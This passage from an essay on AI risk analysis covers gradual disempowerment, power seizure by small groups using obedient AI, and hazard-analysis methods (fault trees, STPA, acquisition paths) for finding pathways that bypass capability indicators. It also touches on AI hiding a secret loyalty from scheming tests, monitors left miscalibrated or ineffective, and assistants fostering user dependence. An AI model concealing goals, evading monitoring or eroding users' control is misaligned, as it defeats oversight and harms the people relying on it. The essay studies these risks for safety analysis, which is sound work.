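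A company can at least reverse the process, because its managers can notice the problem, assign people to relearn the system, or take work back from the AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no central authority, no explicit goals and no deliberately designed way of correcting itself. At that scale, many local decisions to delegate, often rational for the people who make them, can add up to a loss of control. For example, a tax office saves money by letting AI settle routine cases, and no official there is responsible for what happens if every other office does the same.

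### Accumulated harm and power grabs by people

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden AI takeover, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes many smaller harms that people usually class as ethical or social problems, until together they pass a critical threshold. Her main scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. These harms gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

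Monitoring each harm separately could miss this. In a hypothetical society where each of the five harms reduces the ability to recover from shocks by 2% a year, that ability would fall by about 10% in one year and 64% in ten (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An analyst who studied one harm for one year would find a 2% decline, which is easy to dismiss.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. One large sell order set off further selling by trading algorithms, and US share indices plunged and recovered within half an hour, briefly losing almost $1 trillion in market value. Markets had taken years to hand trading over to software, but the crash took minutes. The episode is reasonable evidence that gradual adoption can make a system prone to sudden failure, but poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since prices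 rebounded almost at once.

Kasirzadeh's pathway would produce incidents that we could count. Gradual disempowerment might not, because accidents could become rarer and incomes could rise while people lose their influence. A rising number of AI incidents would therefore be a useful warning of accumulated harm, but a falling number would be only weak evidence against disempowerment.

A small group of people could also take power deliberately, using AI that does exactly what they say. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. A president, general or company head with enough capable and obedient AI would need far fewer of them. This relies on the same reduced dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but here somebody exploits it on purpose and probably much faster.

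In this pathway humans seek the power, so a test for power-seeking in the AI could correctly find none. The AI's perfect obedience might even look like good alignment. The plotters would have a harder time avoiding other indicators. AI that can replace an army's staff or disable an opponent's computer networks would probably trigger indicators for autonomous work and hacking. If developers had secretly trained the AI to serve one person, it would also have to hide that loyalty, and a test for scheming might detect the concealment.

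| Pathway | Indicators that could stay clear | Capabilities that AI still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Self-replication, scheming, power-seeking | Doing most of the work institutions need from people, at lower cost |
| Over-reliance in one organisation | Self-replication, scheming, power-seeking | Some independence, and enough skill to earn trust |
| Accumulated smaller harms | Self-replication, scheming, power-seeking | Moderate skill at persuasion, hacking or surveillance, in wide use |
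| Seizure of power by a small group | Self-replication, power-seeking, and scheming if the AI's loyalty is open | Replacing soldiers, officials and technicians, and probably hacking |

Chin says developers usually base their capability assessments on the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control, rather than a gradual one. Chin describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many AI systems interacting. It stems from general capability, which Chin notes is hard to restrict during development because people want it.

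Gradual disempowerment can't be completed without general AI capability, which in principle makes that capability a good indicator. If AI were clearly unable to do most of the work that institutions need from people, the danger would be some way off. But an alarm on general capability would go off for nearly every commercially viable model, and it wouldn't show whether people were losing influence, which requires measurements of society.

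### Labour's share of income

An obvious candidate indicator is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If AI replaces workers, income should shift from them to the owners of AI systems and computers. Governments already publish this figure regularly for the whole economy, so analysts wouldn't have to persuade companies to release new data.

The difficulty is that quite different changes can produce the same fall. Suppose the labour share drops from 61% to 58%. Any one of these could explain it:

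- AI takes over some work. Companies cut their spending on workers by about 5% and produce as much as before.
- The mix of industries changes. Workers get 40% of income in one group of industries and 70% in another, and the first group grows from 30% to 40% of the economy. No worker's job has changed.
- Companies gain market power. Pay makes up 70% of their costs throughout, but they raise their prices from 15% above cost to 20% above it.

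Offshoring, weaker unions and changes in how statisticians treat self-employed people can also affect the labour share. The US labour share fell noticeably in the 2000s, before today's AI existed, so a continued decline doesn't necessarily have a new cause.

Analysts could narrow down the cause by checking whether pay falls most in the occupations and companies that adopt AI, and whether it falls after they adopt it. This would be far better evidence than the national total, but it might not settle the matter, because companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways. For example, troubled companies might adopt it to cut costs they would have cut anyway.

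Even if AI clearly caused a fall in the labour share, that would show that workers had lost income, not necessarily influence. Workers who own stock might get some of the money back. Voters might tax AI companies and distribute the proceeds, and a small group of essential workers could keep its leverage while earning a small part of total pay. Workers could also lose influence while the labour share stayed the same, for example if a bank kept paying thousands of loan officers to approve whatever its AI recommended.

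### Delegated decisions

Analysts could measure the problem more directly by tracking the proportion of loans, medical referrals or software changes that AI decides without human review, and how often human reviewers overrule it.

Overrule rates are hard to interpret on their own. If an AI makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, a reviewer who catches every mistake will approve 99.9% of the decisions, while one who has stopped reading will approve all of them. Over a few hundred decisions, the two reviewers would usually have the same approval rate. An organisation could distinguish them by inserting deliberate mistakes and counting how many its staff catch. It could test the other half of control, the ability to intervene, by having staff run the system without AI for a day.

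How much influence people lose by delegating a decision also depends on what the decision is about. They lose negligible influence by handing over spelling corrections, but might lose a lot by handing over judgments about which prisoners to release. Any total of delegated decisions would have to weight them by importance, and people would disagree about the weights.

### Dependence in real conversations

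Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have looked for loss of influence among individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered in a given situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are wrong, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

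A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI model rated this potential in each conversation, from none to severe. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or the user might hand over many important decisions to the assistant. The researchers used the same scale for warning signs such as dependence, which ranged from treating AI as one tool among many to being unable, by the user's own account, to get through the day without it.

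Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

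Some users had evidently acted on what the assistant told them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and in 0.018% there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages the assistant had written and later regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret an action don't always tell the assistant.

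The trend over time is more relevant to an early warning but less certain. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But these figures come from conversations that users chose to send in as feedback, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to a particular cause.

In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human ones. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". An earlier screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The rates are probably accurate enough to show which topics are risky, but perhaps not to detect a small change from one year to the next.

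The study connects only loosely to the argument of Kulveit and colleagues (two of whom, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the new study). It covers consumer chats one conversation at a time, while the delegation that would change a state or an economy happens mostly in companies and government offices. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, which is that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflects what their human members value.

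They also distinguish losing a skill from losing influence. Someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by their definition. A useful measure of dependence would therefore have to pick out the skills people need to judge and correct AI, such as an engineer's understanding of the system the AI maintains.

### Formal measures of human power

Other researchers have tried to define influence mathematically. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on how an AI that only gives advice can erode a person's power, lists four requirements for a good measure. It should not depend on assumptions about which goals are likely, and it should capture steering rather than luck. It should also have meaningful values at zero and one, and support an index of how much power a person has lost.

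One existing measure, called POWER, takes a large set of possible goals and averages how well someone could achieve each from their current position. It fails the first two requirements, because whoever calculates it has to decide how likely each goal is, and because a person who gets good results whatever they do scores high without having any control. The second failure is serious here, since the comfortable citizens of a state run entirely by AI would score high for that reason.

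Another measure, confusingly called empowerment, asks how much a person's actions affect what happens next. In the notation of information theory, with $a$ for the action and $s'$ for the resulting state of the world:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(a; s')$$

$I$ is the amount of information that the action carries about the result, and the formula takes the maximum of $I$ over all ways of choosing actions. The score is 2 bits if four choices reliably lead to four different results, and zero if the same thing happens whatever the person chooses. This gives the right result for the comfortable citizen, but it doesn't account for what people care about. Someone who could choose only between four colours of street lamp would also score 2 bits, so the score doesn't show how much of value they had lost.

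A single score for a whole society also hides how influence is distributed among its people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and acknowledges this limitation. A country where everyone scores 0.5 has the same average as one where half the people score 1 and the rest score 0. None of these measures is close to something a government could publish every quarter.

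### Whether people would resist

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and that society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is unlikely because people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes change the direction a technology takes.

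A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose people lose 2% of their original influence in the first year, and each later year's loss is $g$ times the one before:

$$\text{total loss} = 2\% \times (1 + g + g^2 + \dots)$$

If $g$ is 0.8, the losses fade away and never add up to more than 10%. If $g$ is 1.1, people have no influence left within 19 years. Reinforcing feedback raises $g$ and resistance lowers it, so a scenario that leaves out resistance could turn a limited loss into a total one. (Influence isn't really a single number, and $g$ wouldn't stay constant.)

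Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The British government used troops against the Luddites, and mechanisation continued. These cases are good evidence that people resist, but not that resistance changes the outcome. The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which he also mentions, is more encouraging because the writers won limits on the use of AI.

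US voters provided a new test three months after his paper. On 3 November 2026, they voted on 41 local ballot measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

The results support Jedlička's basic point. Many people organised through ordinary politics against a physical part of the AI industry. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) describes the issue spreading to state politics in Texas, where successful Democratic candidates campaigned on it. The new senator had called for an end to a data center tax exemption that could cost the state $3.3 billion, and the new governor had called for a temporary halt to construction.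 These wins don't show that data centers decided the elections, since candidates win for many reasons.

But the votes were mostly about something other than human influence over AI. Voters worried about electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), and pollution also angered them (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Someone can vote against a data center and still let a chatbot write their emails. If companies respond by building cleaner data centers, or building them elsewhere, the resistance may fade while people's dependence on AI continues to grow.

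The score of 40 to 1 also overstates how widespread the opposition is, because these towns aren't a random sample. A restriction is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept the result without giving up their argument. Voters had power in November 2026 because politicians still needed their votes, and gradual disempowerment concerns what happens after that kind of dependence weakens. They also predict that AI will make it harder for people to coordinate, which would make them less able to resist. In the calculation, $g$ might be below 1 now and rise above it later. The ballot measures are evidence only about its present value, and they matter most if people use their current leverage to create lasting protections.

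Jedlička thinks Kulveit and colleagues deal too briefly with open conflict, because they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would keep a revolution in check. If people rebel while governments still rely on human police and soldiers, there is a reasonable chance that some of those forces will refuse to fire. That chance is much smaller once machines have taken over their jobs.

His own account also includes feedback that could make matters worse. He expects workers and companies that depend on the AI industry to form a powerful bloc to defend it, and he notes that a government can entrench the existing order for decades by suppressing a revolt. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

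Differences between countries may be a stronger objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, but Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political systems. If some countries kept people in charge, others could learn from them, and the loss might not be permanent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly attributes humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail in different ways. This protection would weaken if the same few AI models advised most governments, or if the countries that delegated less fell behind economically.

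### Whether aligned AI would protect people's influence

Another objection is that disempowerment on this scale would mean alignment had failed. If everyone had a capable AI that served their interests, it could warn them when they were giving up too much, negotiate for them, and help them organise. People with such an adviser would be unlikely to choose to lose control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a more modest version, in which economic power becomes highly concentrated but stays with people. It argues that even if AI produced most culture, people with money would still decide what to pay for. Those who fell for manipulative content would visibly do badly and lose status, while those who chose content that helped them flourish would gain it. This last prediction seems rather optimistic, since many habits do harm for decades before anyone learns from the example. And if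 a few thousand owners kept all the influence, nearly everyone alive would have lost control even though humans still held it.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that personal AI would help but wouldn't be enough, because companies and states can coordinate better than individuals can. Suppose individuals and large organisations start with equal influence, and AI doubles what individuals can do but triples what organisations can do. Both become more capable, but individuals' share of influence falls from 50% to 40%. As a remedy, the essay proposes a state that actively works to keep its citizens powerful.

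Much of this disagreement comes from the word "aligned". In one common sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer or owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues consider this insufficient because companies and governments could still use AIs to replace people even if every AI met that standard. If "aligned" means acting in humanity's considered interests, the objection is almost true by definition. But companies would have to build such systems, and customers would have to choose them over AI that simply gives its owner an advantage.

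Some evidence suggests that ordinary customers wouldn't reliably do so. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. Although its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Users may have good reasons for liking an assistant that makes decisions for them, and a thumbs-up records only how they felt at the time. Even so, a developer who trains an assistant mainly on users' approval could make it worse at protecting users' influence, without anyone intending it.

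## How analysts list the possible pathways

Kulveit and colleagues identified gradual disempowerment by asking why institutions serve people, and DeepMind's reviewers identified excessive permissions by looking for counterexamples to one safety case. An analyst who wants to know whether harm could bypass an indicator can't assume that someone has already thought of the relevant pathway, and needs a way to search for rival pathways deliberately.

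AI companies have published little about how they list possible pathways. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic procedure. Engineers and nuclear inspectors have several such procedures, and four of them produce noticeably different lists when applied to the biological attack.

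### Working backward from the harm

To build a fault tree, an analyst needs a precise description of the harm and people who understand how it could happen. The result is a list of minimal cut sets, and the attack has three.

To find rival pathways, analysts have to describe only the harm in a fault tree's top event, without specifying AI's role. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, sketch a fault tree whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises a democratic election. Its branches include convincing synthetic media, human overseers who fail to detect the fakes, and recommendation algorithms that spread them. This is a sensible way to find out what AI could contribute, but the term "AI-enabled" excludes elections destabilised by ordinary propaganda. Similarly, a tree with "AI-assisted attack"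 as its top event would exclude attacks by human experts working without AI.

Fault trees also make it easy to forget a condition. The original tree for the attack looked complete even though it had no entry for hands-on laboratory skill. A basic tree doesn't show the order of events either, so it looks the same whether the attacker approached a human expert first or only after a model refused to help.

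### Working forward from a first event

An event tree starts from one event and follows what could happen next, usually through yes-or-no questions about whether each safeguard works. The analyst has to supply the first event, the safeguards, and the order in which they come into play. A small event tree for the attack might look like this:

```
Someone planning an attack asks a leading model for expert help
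├── The model provides it
│   ├── Someone blocks the materials → no attack
│   └── Nobody blocks the materials → attack possible
└── The model refuses or doesn't know
    ├── The person gives up → no attack
    └── The person finds another source of expertise
        ├── Someone blocks the materials → no attack
        └── Nobody blocks the materials → attack possible
```

In this example, the analyst gets five complete sequences, each with an outcome. Switching to another source now has its own branch, which leads the analyst to ask what the attacker does after a refusal.

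However, this tree leaves out an attacker who goes straight to a human expert. The analyst would have to think of that first event by some other means and build another tree for it. Touzet and colleagues' example begins when a company releases a model that can create very convincing phishing schemes, and ends in anything from minor disruption to widespread power failure. It could help defenders prepare for such a release, but it can't include an attack that uses no new model.

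Engineers often combine the two methods, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree for each safeguard that could fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, similarly trace pathways in both directions between the features of an AI system and their effects on society. They warn that an AI system can fail in new ways that no diagram includes, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers didn't anticipate.

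Forward analysis that starts from an AI system misses pathways that rely on a human expert instead. Chin's pathway model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons treats an AI model with the relevant capabilities as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and mass casualties as the consequence. Chin chose capabilities as hazards partly to match what developers already assess, which makes the pathway model useful for deciding what to test. But every pathway in it passes through the capability, so it can't reveal pathways that bypass that capability.

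### Looking for failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part of it breaks. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it for complex systems in which people, organisations and software all affect safety. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
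2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For every control action, ask whether it could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the attack example, one control action is a developer's decision to suspend a user's account. The developer might never suspend it, because each of the user's requests looks harmless. It might suspend legitimate researchers, who then move to models without safeguards. It might act after the user already has the answers, or lift the suspension too early. The analyst then looks for causes. Perhaps the user runs the specialist biological software on a private computer, so the developer sees only part of what the user is doing.

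*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can end up in a hazardous state even when every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it to.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin doser and image generators. The steps worked with some adaptation. Analysts could use them to detect hazards that build up from separate small problems, and to connect harms to the people able to prevent them. But the analysis took time and access. For the insulin system alone, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

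Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and found organisational causes as well as technical ones. For example, security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers object. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Fixing those defects beforehand would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be an impressive result for so little work, but important defects are easier to recognise after an incident than before.

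In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods on a generic AI company whose staff work with a coding agent. They reconstructed the company from public documents and assumed that it already had monitoring, code review and restricted access. STPA produced scenarios in which the safety team correctly decides to stop an agent, but too late, because approval is slow or the alert sits in a queue.

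The second method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to something dangerous, produced four patterns. In one, staff gradually grant more permissions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so several safeguards weaken together. In another, the company upgrades its model overnight while its monitors are still calibrated to the old one. The third method, which checks whether published safety frameworks describe complete systems of control, revealed about 50 gaps. For instance, the frameworks name someone who can expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody with the authority to restrict it.

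Carlucci and colleagues point out that capability tests would not detect any of these problems. But they haven't confirmed that any of them occurs at a real company, and a company may well have an authority that its public documents don't mention. They also say that other analysts using the same documents would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

They considered fault trees and event trees but set them aside, because these methods trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. This criticism is fair to how engineers usually use the methods, but it applies less well to the underlying logic, since the fault tree for the attack includes intent, materials and expertise, none of which is a failed part.

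STPA can also miss pathways that lie outside the boundary of its diagram. Mylius draws the boundary around the AI company, as do Carlucci and colleagues, so their diagrams leave out any biologist willing to help an attacker. A wider boundary could include universities, suppliers and the police, but the diagram would be much harder to analyse in detail.

### Tracing every way to obtain what an attack needs

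The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, uses a method called acquisition path analysis. Its analysts start with the end point, which is enough nuclear material in a form suitable for a weapon. They then use what they know about a state's facilities, materials and industry to trace the technically plausible ways to get there. A state could divert material it has declared to inspectors, misuse a declared facility, build a secret one, or import material secretly, and a single path can combine several of these. The agency uses this list to help decide what its inspectors should look for.

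The analysts don't judge whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. This stops them from dropping a path because the government currently seems friendly.

For the attack, the end point could be expertise. Asking how someone could obtain each kind gives a grid:

| Source of expertise | Misuse ordinary access | Take it | Develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model | Hide the purpose of requests | Steal the model | Train an equivalent |
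| A weaker model with specialist software | Use public versions | Steal restricted software | Adapt an open-weight model |
| A human expert | Hire one under false pretences | Coerce one | Become one |

This gives nine routes instead of three. Some are far-fetched, since hardly any attacker could train a leading model. But the last cell is easy to miss in a fault tree, because "a human expert" suggests a second person when the expert may be the attacker. A clear reading on one developer's model is evidence against only the first two routes in the top row.

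This method needs an actor who is trying to obtain something, so analysts using it would miss an accident with a coding assistant or a society that slowly hands over its decisions to AI. It also suits nuclear weapons unusually well. Analysts can hope to list nearly all the ways to produce the material, because there are only a few and most need large facilities, whereas knowledge can spread in many more ways.

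### People barely notice missing branches

Each method leaves gaps, and people are bad at noticing them. In the classic study, *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, first published in 1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with a tree that was missing three of the branches.

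College students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". When the tree omitted the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches, that share should have risen to 46.8% to include the failures from those branches, but students put it at 14.0%. When the tree instead omitted the battery, fuel system and other engine problems, the share should have been 61.1%, but students put it at 22.7%.

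Experienced mechanics did better, but they raised the last category only about half as much as they should have. They presumably knew that cars have ignition systems, but the tree in front of them had apparently kept them from thinking of it.

Later experiments found the same bias and looked for its causes. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested three possible explanations: people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which category a cause belongs in, or doubt the story the researchers told them. Failing to think of missing causes was a broad threat to people's estimates, and uncertainty about categories sometimes added to it.

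In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. Another of its experiments has an awkward implication for anyone running a brainstorm. People who had to come up with more causes found the task harder, and then put *less* under "all other problems", apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. A long session may therefore leave people overconfident in their list just because they're running out of ideas. (This effect of difficulty was mainly among people with less knowledge of the subject. Those with more relied on the causes they had recalled.)

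None of these experiments involved AI, and estimating why cars break down is much simpler than finding pathways to a catastrophe. But mechanics often see cars that won't start, while no AI analyst has seen the catastrophe they are trying to predict, so analysts are probably no better than mechanics at noticing gaps in their lists.

### How the external reviewers made their list

A reviewer who begins with a developer's list of pathways may not notice what has been left out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers analyse the pathways themselves first, then compare their results with the developer's and work out what the differences mean. This reduces the developer's influence and gives the reviewers a better understanding of the system. The paper also recommends that each reviewer work alone before any group discussion, so that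 they don't simply adopt a colleague's view.

The six members of the review team each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Their experience covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, although some had never worked on a safety case. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter the bias of people who want their own argument to succeed.

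Each reviewer first read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument and built its model of the deployed system. Next, the reviewers brainstormed pathways as a group and chose four to study closely. Two describe how AI could weaken a company's defences, deliberately or through over-reliance, and two describe how AI could then cause severe harm directly. Separating the two kinds is useful because a pathway of the first kind can make one of the second more likely.

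The team didn't entirely follow its own advice, because its members read DeepMind's argument before listing any pathways and made the list as a group. They still found pathways that the argument didn't cover, perhaps because they were looking for counterexamples. A team that hadn't yet read the argument might have found others.

At the end of the project, the reviewers reread their first notes and found several doubts they hadn't developed. One was that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively, which is close to what happened in the testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed a few months later. Keeping such notes takes almost no effort, so there is good reason to keep an idea even after the group has moved on.

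### Estimating what two lists have missed

The overlap between independent lists also gives a rough idea of how many pathways both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this reasoning to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same program.

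Suppose one team lists 12 pathways and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the pathways on the first team's list. If it found half of *all* pathways, and its list has 10, there must be about 20. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the lists and $m$ for the number in common:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different pathways, so about four are missing.

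With lists this short, the estimate is very rough. If the teams decided that one of the six shared pathways was two different ones, the estimate would rise to 24. Whether "a weaker model with biological software" and "an AI agent that runs design programs" are the same pathway is partly subjective, so the teams should agree on matching rules before they compare lists.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the teams search independently and that every pathway is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 pathways. Half are obvious, and each team has a 70% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team would list 12 pathways, with 7.5 in common, and the formula would give a total of about 19. The teams would believe they had together missed about three pathways, when they had missed more than 13.

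Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and a pathway that neither team could have imagined doesn't affect it. AI researchers who read the same papers are likely to share many blind spots, and may share more if they use the same AI model for ideas. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to suggest scenarios and patterns, and warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider.

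The estimate is most useful when it suggests that many pathways are still missing. If two teams list 12 and 10 pathways with only two in common, the estimated total is 60, of which they have found 20. This estimate doesn't hold if the teams deliberately divided the subject between them. Two nearly identical lists are weaker evidence that the search is almost complete, because the teams may just think alike.

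### What a pathway must specify

Vague stories and split entries can make a list of pathways look more thorough than it is. "AI destabilises science until somebody builds a weapon" is too vague because nobody could say what evidence would count against it. Splitting a pathway into several entries can also distort judgments about which pathways matter. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches.

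Touzet and colleagues say that a well-formed scenario should name the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where safeguards could succeed or fail, and the final harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others. For instance, a model's high score on a biology exam isn't evidence that its user could get the materials.

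The external reviewers also recorded which AI capabilities each pathway requires. This entry matters most for testing an indicator because it shows which pathways are rivals.

The pathway that combines a weaker model with specialist software passes these tests fairly well. It starts with someone who intends an attack and can get materials but lacks expertise. That person connects an open-weight model to biological software, uses the results to plan the work, and carries it out in a laboratory. The attempt could fail if suppliers refuse to sell the materials or the person lacks hands-on skill. There is evidence for some of these steps. Cai and colleagues measured how well models operate such software, and Hong and colleagues measured how well novices do laboratory work. The evidence is weakest for the physical work, but it's clear what further evidence to look for.

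Two pathways should also count as separate only if they differ in a way that matters, such as the capabilities they need or the safeguards that could stop them. Attacks planned with two different open-weight models would normally be a single entry.

If analysts applied these rules too strictly, they would exclude gradual disempowerment, which has no single starting event and whose steps are much harder to test than an attacker's. A reasonable compromise is to keep unfinished ideas on a second list, note what each one lacks, and move them to the main list when someone supplies what is missing.

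Analysts should also record what they reject and why. Carlucci and colleagues discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Analysts might have to restore the first if a company lacks those safeguards.

### When to stop

Analysts who want to show that a clear reading doesn't rule out a harm can stop searching once they find one credible rival pathway, but a developer who claims that there are no rivals needs a complete list.

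Most uses fall somewhere in between. Analysts who want to estimate background risk or choose new indicators can reasonably stop when further searching no longer changes the decision. Suppose a third team adds five pathways, but customs officers and materials suppliers could stop all of them in the same way as pathways already on the list. A government's plans might not change much. A new pathway that avoids every existing safeguard would be a better reason to continue.

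Any list of pathways soon becomes incomplete, because new software or permissions can open new ones. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models as new test results and incidents come in, which seems better than waiting for an annual review.

The list also needs a residual category for "some other way", but including one isn't enough. In the car experiments, everyone who saw a pruned tree also saw the category "all other problems" and still gave it far too little weight.

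## How analysts weigh competing pathways

To decide which pathways to take seriously, most analysts compare how probable each one is and how much harm it would do. Anyone designing an early warning also needs to know how much time there would be to react.

Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, which is a reasonable starting point but can hide important differences. A pathway with a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion in damage has the same expected cost, $1 billion a year, as one with a 0.01% annual chance of causing $10 trillion. Many people would worry more about the second, because society might not recover from it.

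Warning time can change the ranking of pathways again. If suppliers need six months to tighten their checks on dangerous materials, an indicator that gives two weeks' notice won't help them much, even if it monitors the most likely pathway. Gradual disempowerment would probably give years of notice, but the signs are ambiguous, and people could lose the power to respond while they argue about them.

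### Evidence that favours one pathway

Suppose investigators believe that someone is preparing the biological attack, and they want to know where the expertise is coming from. They put 60% on a weaker model with specialist software and 40% on a human expert. Then they learn that the suspect has bought laboratory equipment, which they would have expected with 80% probability in either case. With $R_1$ for the software route, $R_2$ for the human expert and $O$ for the observation, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

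$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid O)}{P(R_2 \mid O)} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)} \times \frac{P(O \mid R_1)}{P(O \mid R_2)} = \frac{60}{40} \times \frac{80}{80} = 1.5$$

The odds are unchanged, so the software route stays at 60%. The purchase makes some kind of attack more likely, but it can't help investigators choose between the two routes.

Now suppose the analysts find an open-weight model connected to biological software on the suspect's computer. They put the chance of finding this at 70% if the suspect used the software route and 10% if a human expert helped. The finding is seven times as likely on the software route, so the odds in favour of that route rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 7 = 10.5, a probability of 91%. Statisticians call the factor of 7 the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one pathway over another.

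Like the equipment purchase, a lot of evidence about AI risk fits more than one pathway. If AI models score higher on biology exams, for instance, the danger could be growing through the newest models or through weaker models with better software, since the same research tends to improve both.

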